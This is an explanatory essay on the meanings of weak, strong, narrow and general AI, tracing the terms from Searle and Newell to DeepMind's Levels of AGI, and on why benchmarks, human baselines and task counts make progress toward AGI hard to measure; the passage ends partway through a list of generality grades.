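# Narrow AI, strong AI and the measurement of progress toward general intelligence

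## What do weak, strong, narrow and general AI mean?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that performs one task or a clearly limited set of tasks, such as playing chess or ranking web search results. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with broad ability at about the human level or above. People often describe the history of the field as a move from narrow systems toward general ones, and many use the older terms "weak" and "strong" for the same move. The question is whether anyone can use this distinction to measure how far AI has come and how far it still has to go.

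In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president said that he personally thought so too. Neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so nobody could check the claim. In a Scientific American article from the same month, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser observes that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while others still exclude every existing system. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to people using different definitions without saying so.

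In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that without a clear measure of progress, people underestimate some AI tools and overhype others, and policymakers cannot easily write sensible rules because they cannot tell how advanced the technology is.

### Three properties under one set of names

These terms are confusing partly because people use them for three different properties: whether a system has a mind, how many tasks it can do, and how well it does them.

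"Weak AI" and "strong AI" were originally names for claims about the mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used "weak AI" for the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. In later popular use, "strong AI" means AI with human-level general ability. This meaning concerns the tasks a system can do and leaves open whether the system thinks or feels.

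"Narrow" and "general" describe how many tasks an AI system can perform. *Information technology* (2022), an AI vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines general AI as a system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". A note under the entry adds that people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform all the tasks a human can. The entry therefore covers two quite different meanings, since a system could perform a broad range of tasks without performing every task a human can.

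The ISO/IEC wording also brings in the remaining property, performance, which is how well a system does a given task. Performance is distinct from generality, but counting the tasks a system can do requires first setting a standard of performance. Suppose a system can do a hundred tasks well enough to be of some use and five of them as well as a professional. Its generality is a hundred at the lower standard and five at the higher one. Raising the standard never increases the count. A claim about how general a system is therefore needs to specify the standard, which many public arguments about AGI leave out.

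A machine can perform a task very well without having general ability or a mind. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person, but it does only arithmetic. Searle used the adding machine as a clear example of something that understands nothing, and few people would disagree with him.

A chatbot is nearly the opposite case. The same program will translate a letter, write computer code and explain a tax form, sometimes very well and sometimes badly. Musser illustrates the contrast with the earliest large language models, which were barely articulate but already general. People who agree completely about a chatbot's abilities still disagree about whether it has a mind. Searle held that a program could give the same answers as a native Chinese speaker while nothing in the machine understood Chinese. His critics replied that the system as a whole might understand it.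 Neither side would have reason to change its view if a chatbot learned to do twice as many tasks.

A honeybee can do few things by human standards, and far fewer than a chatbot. It finds flowers, flies home and signals to other bees where the food is. Yet some biologists and philosophers think that a bee may have some experience, such as feeling something when it is hurt or fed. They could be wrong, but what a bee or a chatbot can do does not settle whether it has experience. There would be no contradiction if the bee had experience and the chatbot had none.

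In ordinary conversation, people often confuse the three properties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, which is a level of performance, or want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Progress can be measured without settling whether a machine has a mind. Burnell and colleagues deliberately take this approach, with a framework that covers what a system can accomplish and leaves out how it does so. This is reasonable because there is no accepted test for a mind, while much about ability can be tested today. But no result obtained this way, however high, is evidence for strong AI in Searle's sense.

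### Language models, benchmarks and baselines

Most of the systems in dispute are language models or have one at their core. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. During training, the model predicts the next piece, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right piece a little more likely next time. The finished model can write whole answers by predicting one piece after another, and developers train it further to follow requests. Agüera y Arcas notes that predicting text is one specific task, like playing chess, but users can ask the resulting model to do an open-ended range of things. Whether someone calls the model narrow or general therefore depends on whether they count the tasks it was trained on or the tasks it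 can do.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred exam questions with one point for each right answer. A score of 80% is not enough by itself to judge whether a system is good, because the questions may have been easy.

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI system, and it depends heavily on who is in the group. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They would get the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the AI system, and the result would be the percentage of them that the system outperforms. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design research experiments, has a far more demanding baseline. *TasteVal* recruited 24 people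 with directly relevant research experience and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of these experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. A system could outperform nearly every adult in the DeepMind sample and still score below the *TasteVal* baseline, so a headline could truthfully describe it as either above or below human level.

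Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 reported a human baseline. Of those, one stated how much time people had, and one gave the screen resolution. These details matter because a person who has ten seconds and a blurred picture is much easier to beat than one who has ten minutes and a sharp picture.

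An operational definition lists the observations that would settle whether a term applies. The best-known one in this field is Alan Turing's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts how Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People can run this test, but it may answer a different question from the original one. Searle objected on these grounds that a machine could pass and understand nothing. Operational definitions of AGI carry the same risk. For example, one could count a system as AGI if it outperforms half of the DeepMind sample on each of the ten mental faculties in that framework. Researchers could check this, but a critic could still ask why the threshold is half and why those ten faculties were chosen.

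### What a stable measure requires

Any definition can be made checkable by stipulating how to check it, so a stable basis for measurement must meet four requirements besides being checkable.

Competent judges often disagree about whether a system is AGI, even when they have the same evidence. In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people mostly agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. It can be similarly unclear whether a system is "narrow". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, among general-purpose systems, because people can adapt such models to a variety of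 tasks. A careful reader of the ISO/IEC vocabulary could just as well classify it as narrow AI, which the standard describes as focused on defined tasks that address a specific problem.

The standard should also stay fixed while systems improve. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after each advance, as when programs beat people at chess and then at Go. If the standard moves every time a system reaches it, the remaining distance never shrinks, however much systems improve. Some changes are justified, as when researchers learned from the success of chess programs that chess demands less general ability than they had supposed, and so was a poor test. But whoever changes the standard has to rescore the older systems under the new one, or the old and new results can't be compared.

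A measure of general intelligence should register partial progress. A yes-or-no test doesn't, because a chess program from 1990 and a chatbot from 2026 can both get a "no" despite the enormous difference between them. Measuring the percentage of people a system outperforms works better, but it misses progress at both ends of the scale. A system scores zero until it outperforms the weakest person in the sample, and once it has passed the strongest, it stays at 100 however much it improves. Ben Goertzel, who helped bring the term AGI into use, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

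Finally, the result should not depend on arbitrary choices. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level intelligence" on this ground. People differ by education, culture and available tools, and there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities and no fixed amount of time or computing power. The paper concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define a theoretical property. That seems right about the phrase on its own. The objection is weaker against a comparison with a named group on named tasks, which is a valid measurement even if it measures something narrower than general intelligence.

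How abilities are combined can matter as much as which people are in the sample. Take two imaginary systems scored out of 100 on language and on finding their way through a building. System A gets 90 and 20, and System B gets 60 and 45. A has the higher average, 55 to 52.5. B leads by 45 to 20 if we compare their lowest scores instead, on the argument that a general system should have no crippling weakness. Both rules are defensible. The software around a model makes a similar difference. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, but concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. They compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator.

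Everyday temperature meets these requirements, though they may look too strict for anything but physics. Two people with working thermometers will agree on how warm a bath is. The reading at which water counts as warm does not rise as heaters improve. A thermometer shows a rise of one degree. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary but harmless, since F = 1.8 × C + 32 converts any reading and the hotter of two baths is the same on both scales.

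In the eighteenth century, Fahrenheit, Réaumur and Celsius each had their own temperature scale, and Celsius's original one ran backwards, with 0 for boiling water and 100 for freezing. A harder problem than the different numbering was that mercury and alcohol thermometers, even when marked to agree at two fixed points, gave different readings in between, because the two liquids do not expand in proportion to each other. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale based on the theory of heat engines, which did not depend on the behaviour of any particular liquid.

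So rival definitions do not by themselves rule out a stable measure of general ability. Mercury and alcohol both rose as a bath warmed, so the early thermometers ranked two baths in the same order, even while their makers argued about how much hotter one was. But ranking Systems A and B by their lowest score instead of their average reverses their order.

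## How did the terms change meaning?

### When "weak" meant general

The aim of building a general program is almost as old as the field. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon produced the first version of the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which they used to study problem-solving in general and how people solve problems. Newell (1963) explained in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* that the name expressed an "aspiration" for the program to handle a wide range of tasks, and also reflected a design that in many respects did not depend on the task.

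GPS compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked up in a table which operations could reduce that kind of difference. If it could not yet apply a suitable operation, it set a smaller goal of making that operation possible.

In one run, GPS had to turn the logical formula "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so one step is to swap them. One half then has an "if" where the goal has an "or". A rule of logic allows "if not P, then Q" to be replaced with "P or Q", which is equivalent. Swapping P and Q then produces the goal formula.

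The core of GPS dealt with objects, operations and differences in the abstract and contained no rules of logic. A programmer had to write a separate part for each kind of problem. The 1963 version had two such parts, one for logic and one for a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, compared with 3,000 for the two special parts together. GPS was general in its design, since more than half of the problem-solving code served for either kind of problem, but this version could handle only those two kinds.

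Even that depended on people, because a programmer did much of the work of structuring a problem before GPS ran. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what GPS needed before it could start: a test for a solution, terms for describing each state of the problem, the operations, the possible differences between states, and a table linking those differences to operations. An architect designing a house starts without a definite test of success or a complete list of options. Simon saw no reason why AI would need new kinds of process to handle such problems, but he conceded that much of the effort of solving a problem goes into giving it structure.

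Newell called the general methods "weak". A weak method, such as trying every combination on a safe, needs little knowledge of the problem, so it applies widely but can be very slow. A strong method works for only one class of problems, but solves them much faster by exploiting their structure. According to Simon, Newell described ill-structured problems as those for which only weak methods are available.

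In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Bennett and Dietterich write that Newell mainly wanted to clarify how a method's generality relates to its power, or efficiency. They illustrate the trade-off with a simple equation, such as x + 3 = 10. A program could try whole numbers in turn until one fits. With some algebra, a programmer can replace it with a program that produces 7 immediately. The fast program is useless for any other equation, whereas the slow one needs only a new test to solve x² + x = 12.

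In this vocabulary, "weak" was closer to today's "general", and "strong" to today's "narrow". Calling a method weak was not an insult. Laird and Newell suggested in *A Universal Weak Method* that the weak methods "may form the basic methods for all intelligent systems".

The field's focus shifted from specialised programs towards general ones and then back again. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, lists "power versus generality" among about three dozen disputes and dates it to between 1965 and 1975. Most of the major early programs each tackled a single hard task, such as chess or proving theorems. Critics objected that these programs lacked the common sense to do things that people find trivial. Many researchers then turned to small puzzles about everyday reasoning, such as how a monkey could reach some bananas. By 1975 attention had returned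 to large practical problems, with expert systems that relied on extensive knowledge of one subject. Chess programs had also become highly successful by examining about a million positions per move.

John McCarthy, another founder of the field, had called for more general programs as early as 1959. He titled his 1971 Turing Award lecture "Generality in Artificial Intelligence", but later admitted in a paper of the same name that the topic had been overambitious (McCarthy, 1986). Newell was wary of such dichotomies, writing that scientists almost always define them vaguely and that "their clarity seldom improves with time and discussion".

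### Searle's two claims

Searle's distinction came from philosophy and was unrelated to weak and strong methods. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He argued only against strong AI, which he divided into two claims. The first is that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other cognitive states, and the second is that the program thereby explains human cognition.

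People can make the weak or the strong claim about the same program. Searle's main example was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. If a story says that a man in a restaurant got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, most people will conclude that he didn't eat it, and Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions about restaurants. A supporter of weak AI could use such a program to test a theory of how people follow stories, while a supporter of strong AI would also say that the program itself understands the story. Schank's programs would be called narrow AI today, even though Searle used them to discuss strong AI.

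Searle's argument against the strong claim is the Chinese room. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Without his knowing it, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands no Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. The best-known reply is that Searle is only part of a system of man, rules and paper, and that the whole system understands. He answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that a second system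 inside him understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle thought this assumed what they had to prove.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the debate as inconclusive. Whoever is right, Searle's question can't be used to measure progress, because his thought experiment assumes from the start that the machine answers perfectly. If perfect answers are not evidence of understanding, a rise from 60% to 90% on a test isn't either. Searle accepted that people understand things to different degrees. He understood English well, French less well and German less still. But he wrote that a computer's understanding was zero rather than partial, the same as his car's, so on his view the best model of 2026 understands no more than Schank's programs did.

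Searle applied the same reasoning to robots. If a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, he thought it would be rational to believe that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. If we then learned that a formal program produced the behaviour, he thought we should drop the belief, even though the robot's behaviour had not changed.

The opposite view does not supply a scale either. Searle quotes McCarthy as writing that even machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". If McCarthy is right, machines had beliefs long before computers existed, so a better chess program does not bring machines closer to having beliefs.

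Searle also objected in advance to changing the meaning of "strong AI". Some of his critics at Berkeley suggested that engineers would one day build devices with whatever physical properties a mind requires, and that this would be artificial intelligence too. Searle did not dispute the prediction, but he complained that it redefined strong AI as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition. The original, precise claim was that mental processes are computations on formal symbols. Once people gave up that claim, he wrote, his objections no longer had a testable hypothesis to address. He meant a hypothesis about the nature of mind, which philosophers could test by argument and counterexample but a benchmark could not settle.

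Even accounts of Searle's distinction have since altered it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weak AI as the view that computers only simulate thought, but Searle's definition did not rule out computers that think. A researcher could accept weak AI in his sense, believing that computers are excellent tools for psychology, and also believe that some of them think, which would be inconsistent under the encyclopedia's version.

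### How AGI got its name

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war. It was written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for technology of building things molecule by molecule. Gubrud warned that such manufacturing and advanced artificial general intelligence might both arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first century, with consequences well beyond what the Pentagon was planning for. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do work in industry or the military that would otherwise need human intelligence.

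Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* describes factories that copy themselves and, with sufficiently advanced computers, run without people, so that a country could multiply its arsenal within days. Rivals would then be afraid of falling even slightly behind. This argument depends on what the machines can do, not on whether they understand what they are making, so Gubrud's term left out the question that Searle had made part of "strong AI". Few people in AI noticed the term at the time.

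The term came into wide use by another route. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he did not love the name but liked it better than the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

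The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, but Goertzel had two objections to the term. First, the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and it seemed needlessly insulting to call existing systems weak when one of them, IBM's Deep Blue, was a very strong chess player. Kurzweil avoided this by contrasting strong AI with "narrow AI", but "strong" and "narrow" are not opposites, since Deep Blue was both. Second, "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy. Goertzel described it a little loosely, as the hypothesis that we should assume a system has a mind if it behaves as though it does. Searle's version was about running the right program.

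Goertzel saw problems with the new name too. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, because every system will be better at some kinds of problem than others. He still thought some could be more general than others, and proposed a formal definition that separated the generality of a system's intelligence from its degree. The word "intelligence" also bothered him, because he thought nobody had a completely clear idea of what it means outside very abstract mathematics. Legg had helped to collect more than seventy definitions of it. The new name removed the confusion with Searle's "strong AI" but left open how broad a system has to be and how well it has to perform.

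In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher at Stanford, proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test, in which machines would have to do the jobs that people do for pay. He would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. He argued for building general systems that could learn jobs, starting from a limited set of built-in abilities, rather than a separate machine for each job.

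Nilsson's test gives partial credit, unlike the Turing test, and it needs no theory of the mind. It also measures something that matters to people outside the field, and OpenAI later put economically valuable work into its own definition of AGI. One weakness is that the score would be the same whether one machine had learned a thousand jobs or a thousand machines each did one. Another is that the list of jobs changes, partly because of automation. If machines can do three of the ten jobs in an economy, the score is 30%. If employers then automate those three and a new survey lists only the jobs that people still do, the score drops to zero out of seven, although the machines are as capable as before. A fixed list of jobs from a given year would prevent this, but it would become less and less like the real economy.

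### The AI effect

Many AI researchers complain of a similar problem with the word "intelligence". Once a machine can do a task, people stop regarding that task as a sign of intelligence, which researchers call the "AI effect". The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with a well-known version of this idea, that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Newell wrote in 1983 that people deny machines whichever mental abilities seem problematic at the time. In the 1940s people argued about whether a machine could have a purpose, and in the 1950s about whether it could be intelligent. In the 1960s, once programs had made some progress in solving problems, people occasionally said that machines might solve problems but could never really learn.

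This is Newell's testimony about a history he took part in, and he cautioned readers that he was also a partisan in parts of it. He doesn't count the statements or show that the same people made them before and after each advance. Some of the shifts also look reasonable by his own account. He thought the theory of feedback had settled the question of purpose, but he pointed out that this left the question of intelligence open, since animals plainly have purposes but limited intelligence. A critic who accepted that a machine could have a purpose and then asked whether it could reason was asking a new question without withdrawing credit for the earlier advance.

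Newell's history also describes how MACSYMA, a system that manipulated mathematical expressions for physicists and engineers, lost the AI label. It grew out of two earlier AI projects, but its leaders described it as "not part of AI". This looks like the AI effect, except that the leaders were distancing themselves from AI's methods because they favoured careful mathematical analysis of the problem over rules of thumb. Theorem-proving and chess programs kept the label, at least in Newell's telling, even after chess programs became very successful.

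In 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported experimental evidence of a related effect: after learning about advances in AI, people rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. But someone could change their mind about what makes us human and still regard chess as a test of intelligence. To test the AI effect directly, researchers would have to ask comparable groups, over many years, whether a particular task requires intelligence, and see whether the answers changed after a machine succeeded at it. They would also have to distinguish people who were protecting human pride from people who had learned something about the task.

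Individual examples of the AI effect are real, but the claim that it is a general law of how people react to AI rests mostly on anecdotes. Researchers can still guard against the effect by writing down in advance what a success would mean.

### What "strong AI" means now

The older meanings of "strong AI" are still used alongside the newer ones. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gives both. It first defines the terms philosophically, with weak AI as the idea that machines could act as if they were intelligent and strong AI as the idea that such machines would really be thinking. It then notes that "strong AI" has come to mean human-level or general AI. The philosophical meaning of "weak AI" has also changed, since Searle's version did not predict that computers would ever act intelligently in all areas.

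Companies have mixed the meanings more thoroughly. In its introductory material, IBM has used "strong AI" as another name for AGI and also said that such a machine would be conscious and self-aware. The leading AI laboratories mostly use "AGI" instead, including in recent claims that it has arrived.

Some writers define strong AI as far above the human level. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, uses the term "AGI (strong AI)" and defines AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities in all relevant domains. Most authors would call that superintelligence. A machine exactly as capable as a person would not meet this definition, although it would easily count as strong AI in the textbook's later sense. Whether it counted in Searle's sense would depend on whether it was conscious and how it was built.

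The historian Michael Bess also uses "strong AI" in the popular sense in *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020). He expects that, without effective regulation, a messy series of small improvements will gradually blur the line between narrow AI and AGI, but he also discusses what may happen once machines begin "crossing the threshold of AGI". If the improvements are that gradual, people could agree about every one of them and still disagree by years about when a machine crossed the threshold.

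## Can real systems be sorted into narrow and general?

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed attempt to sort real systems into narrow and general. Google DeepMind released the framework in 2023 and revised it in September 2025. It places each system in a grid according to its generality and performance.

Generality has only two values, narrow and general. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

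Performance has six levels, most of which compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill. A system at the 90th percentile on a task does it at least as well as about 90 out of 100 of those adults. For English writing, the comparison group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
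| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models on some tasks | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
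| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

A system must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to earn that level in the general column, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but performed at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. They therefore classed the models as Level 1 general systems, or "Emerging AGI".

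People who disagree about which level of the grid should be called "AGI" could still agree on where to place ChatGPT. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because of their breadth, which corresponds to Emerging AGI in the grid. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition Morris and colleagues match with Exceptional AGI, three levels higher.

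### Where the grid strains

Morris and colleagues list ChatGPT as an example of Emerging AGI, but they also place the best language models of 2023 under Competent Narrow AI, next to Siri and Alexa, "for a subset of tasks". They present this as an example of a system that straddles levels. The double listing fairly describes the models' uneven ability, but it also changes what the table's columns classify. Siri is in the narrow column because of everything it can do, while the language models are there because of selected tasks they do well. By the same method, a translator who also drives, cooks and raises children would be a narrow intelligence if we considered only her translations.

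Morris and colleagues never specify what percentage of tasks counts as "most tasks". At one point they write that a system could count as having a level, for practical purposes, if it passed the majority of a future benchmark at that level. They also expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and leave the exact figure as an open research question. Suppose a model matches the median skilled adult on 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and an unskilled person on the other 30. It is a Competent AGI if the rule is a majority, and an Emerging AGI if the rule is 90%.

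Morris and colleagues don't provide a list of tasks either, partly because they think people from many organisations and disciplines should help to choose them. They want a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks. This is sensible, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. But if testers add 20 tasks and the imaginary model falls short of the median on all of them, the share of tasks on which it reaches the median drops from 70% to 58%, although the model hasn't changed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the framework with making generality an explicit axis. But it objects that no fixed procedure governs such revisions, and that choosing and certifying the tests remains tied to the laboratory that wrote the levels.

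Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate, and at least one does not seem to follow their own rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the Expert standard is the 90th percentile of adults who have the skill, which is much higher. They add that the system may be only Competent in practice because few users can write the prompts that bring out its best work, so its level also depends on the user's skill.

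In Google DeepMind's later framework, Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of educated adults, which also includes people who lack the skill being tested. A program that writes mediocre Finnish might score below the median fluent Finnish speaker but above nearly everyone in a sample from Texas.

### Placements since 2023

The example systems in the grid are now old. The 2025 revision renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 assessment of language models and the statement that no public system had reached Competent AGI. Burnell and colleagues (2026) illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems and do not apply it to any real ones.

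*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about what might follow AGI, comes closest to a new placement of current models. It equates AGI with the Competent AGI level and describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Shane Legg, who co-wrote both this paper and *Levels of AGI*, still held this view in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, he thought it was too early to declare AGI and kept his estimate of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

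Neither source assigns a level to a current model. But the general column has no level between Emerging and Competent, so if the best models of 2026 are not yet Competent AGI, they are still Emerging AGI, in the same cell as Llama 2. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Llama 2 could not have done either. Today's models may still not be general enough to count as Competent, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading systems match experts on many professional and scientific tests but fail at some basic tasks. An Emerging rating reflects those failures but doesn't show the three years of progress since Llama 2.

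Other writers classify the same products as narrow. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines narrow AI as a system that can perform a single narrow function at human level or better, and gives ChatGPT, Siri and Alexa as examples, though it notes that some people think current models have passed that stage. ChatGPT has no obvious single function, except perhaps predicting text.

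### Method, model or product

Real systems are hard to sort partly because "system" can mean at least three things, and one of them can be general while another is narrow. It can mean a learning method (a procedure for producing models from data or experience), a trained model (the result of running that procedure), or a product (what people use, including its interface, tools and restrictions).

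Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run exactly. Because AIXI is a learning method, they argue that it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training algorithm, not with the finished model. The finished model has already been trained, while AIXI starts without having seen any data. They add that a more specialised method may well beat AIXI on some benchmarks, and that AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only when the set of tasks is broad enough.

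#### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network estimates from a position who is winning and which moves are worth considering. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead and choose a move. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates better match the search's choices and the results of the games, which improves the next round of searching.

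DeepMind ran this procedure separately for each game and got three separate players. The chess player can't play Go, and each player is narrow by any ordinary standard. The method is broader because it works for many games in which two players take turns and can see the whole board, but it wouldn't help with translating a letter. Someone could also combine the three players into one product that plays all three games, without any of them learning anything new.

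Levels of AGI gives AlphaZero a single entry, as Superhuman Narrow AI, one level above Deep Blue. Both ratings are reasonable for the trained players, but the grid shows only that AlphaZero plays better, not that its method is more general. Engineers and chess experts built Deep Blue specifically for chess, with a great deal of chess knowledge in its hardware and software, whereas AlphaZero's method could be used to train a new player from scratch for another game. That generality is probably a more important advance than the stronger play.

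#### AlphaFold

Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold as Superhuman Narrow AI because it performs one task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, better than the world's top scientists. Although the task is narrow, biologists use the predicted structures for many purposes, including studying diseases, designing drugs and engineering enzymes.

AlphaFold is a narrow model, even though many different people use its predictions. It does the same thing for all of them, just as a map does for hikers, soldiers and couriers, and they do the rest of the work themselves. Its learning method is also narrow, unlike AlphaZero's, because its designers built knowledge about proteins and their geometry into the network.

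AlphaFold 3, the later version that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as general-purpose, is harder to classify. It also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and other molecules. Someone could call this one task, predicting the structure of biological molecules, or several tasks, one for each kind of molecule. The program is the same either way, and the biology doesn't determine where one task ends and the next begins, so whoever counts the tasks has to decide.

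#### A self-driving car

A self-driving car has one job, but its designers can't list in advance every situation it may meet, such as roadworks, a child chasing a ball or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. One could argue that a system that can cope with them all must be fairly general.

Morris and colleagues disagree, and would rate a car that could drive itself anywhere, in all conditions, as Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also treat self-driving software as a standard example of narrow AI. They observe that a self-driving car could not submit a valid move if someone held a chessboard in front of its camera.

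As a product, a self-driving car is narrow. An open environment makes driving harder, and a car that handles more situations performs better, but it still can't do other jobs. How well it performs also depends on which driver it is compared with. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing the car with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. A car could outperform an unaided driver and still perform worse than an assisted one.

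A self-driving car can be narrow even if the model inside it is general. A company could build the driving software on a large general model that can also explain the rules of chess, then connect it only to the steering, brakes and accelerator. The car would only drive, but the model might be able to do other things if someone connected it to a keyboard.

#### A chatbot that only handles refunds

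Companies already build narrow products on general language models. Suppose a shop instructs such a model to discuss only orders, deliveries and refunds. A customer who asks for help with a poem gets a polite refusal, even though the method and the trained model are as general as before.

Google DeepMind's two frameworks seem to lead to different classifications of the shop's chatbot. One principle of Levels of AGI is to judge a system by what it could do, not by how people deploy it. The shop's instructions are part of the deployment, so the chatbot would still count as general. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system as people use it, partly because developers often don't disclose its components, which may also be hard to separate. A tester who followed that advice strictly would find that the chatbot refuses nearly every task.

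Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that one underlying model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings, and they ask when a changed agent should count as a different agent. Tools and memory can widen what a product does, just as instructions can narrow it, and the harness around a model also affects its test scores. Which label is useful depends on the purpose. A shop manager deciding whether the chatbot can replace a telephone line needs to know about the product, while someone worried about what a hacker could do with a stolen copy needs to know about the model, because the hacker would not keep the shop's instructions. The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them.

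### Finer grades

If two columns are too few, the obvious remedy is to add more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality above zero:

- G.1: the system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer its ability even to closely related tasks.
- G.2: it masters a closely related set of tasks, such as playing board games.
- G.3: it works across several domains that call for different mental abilities, such as language, logic and creative work.
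- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do every human cognitive task.

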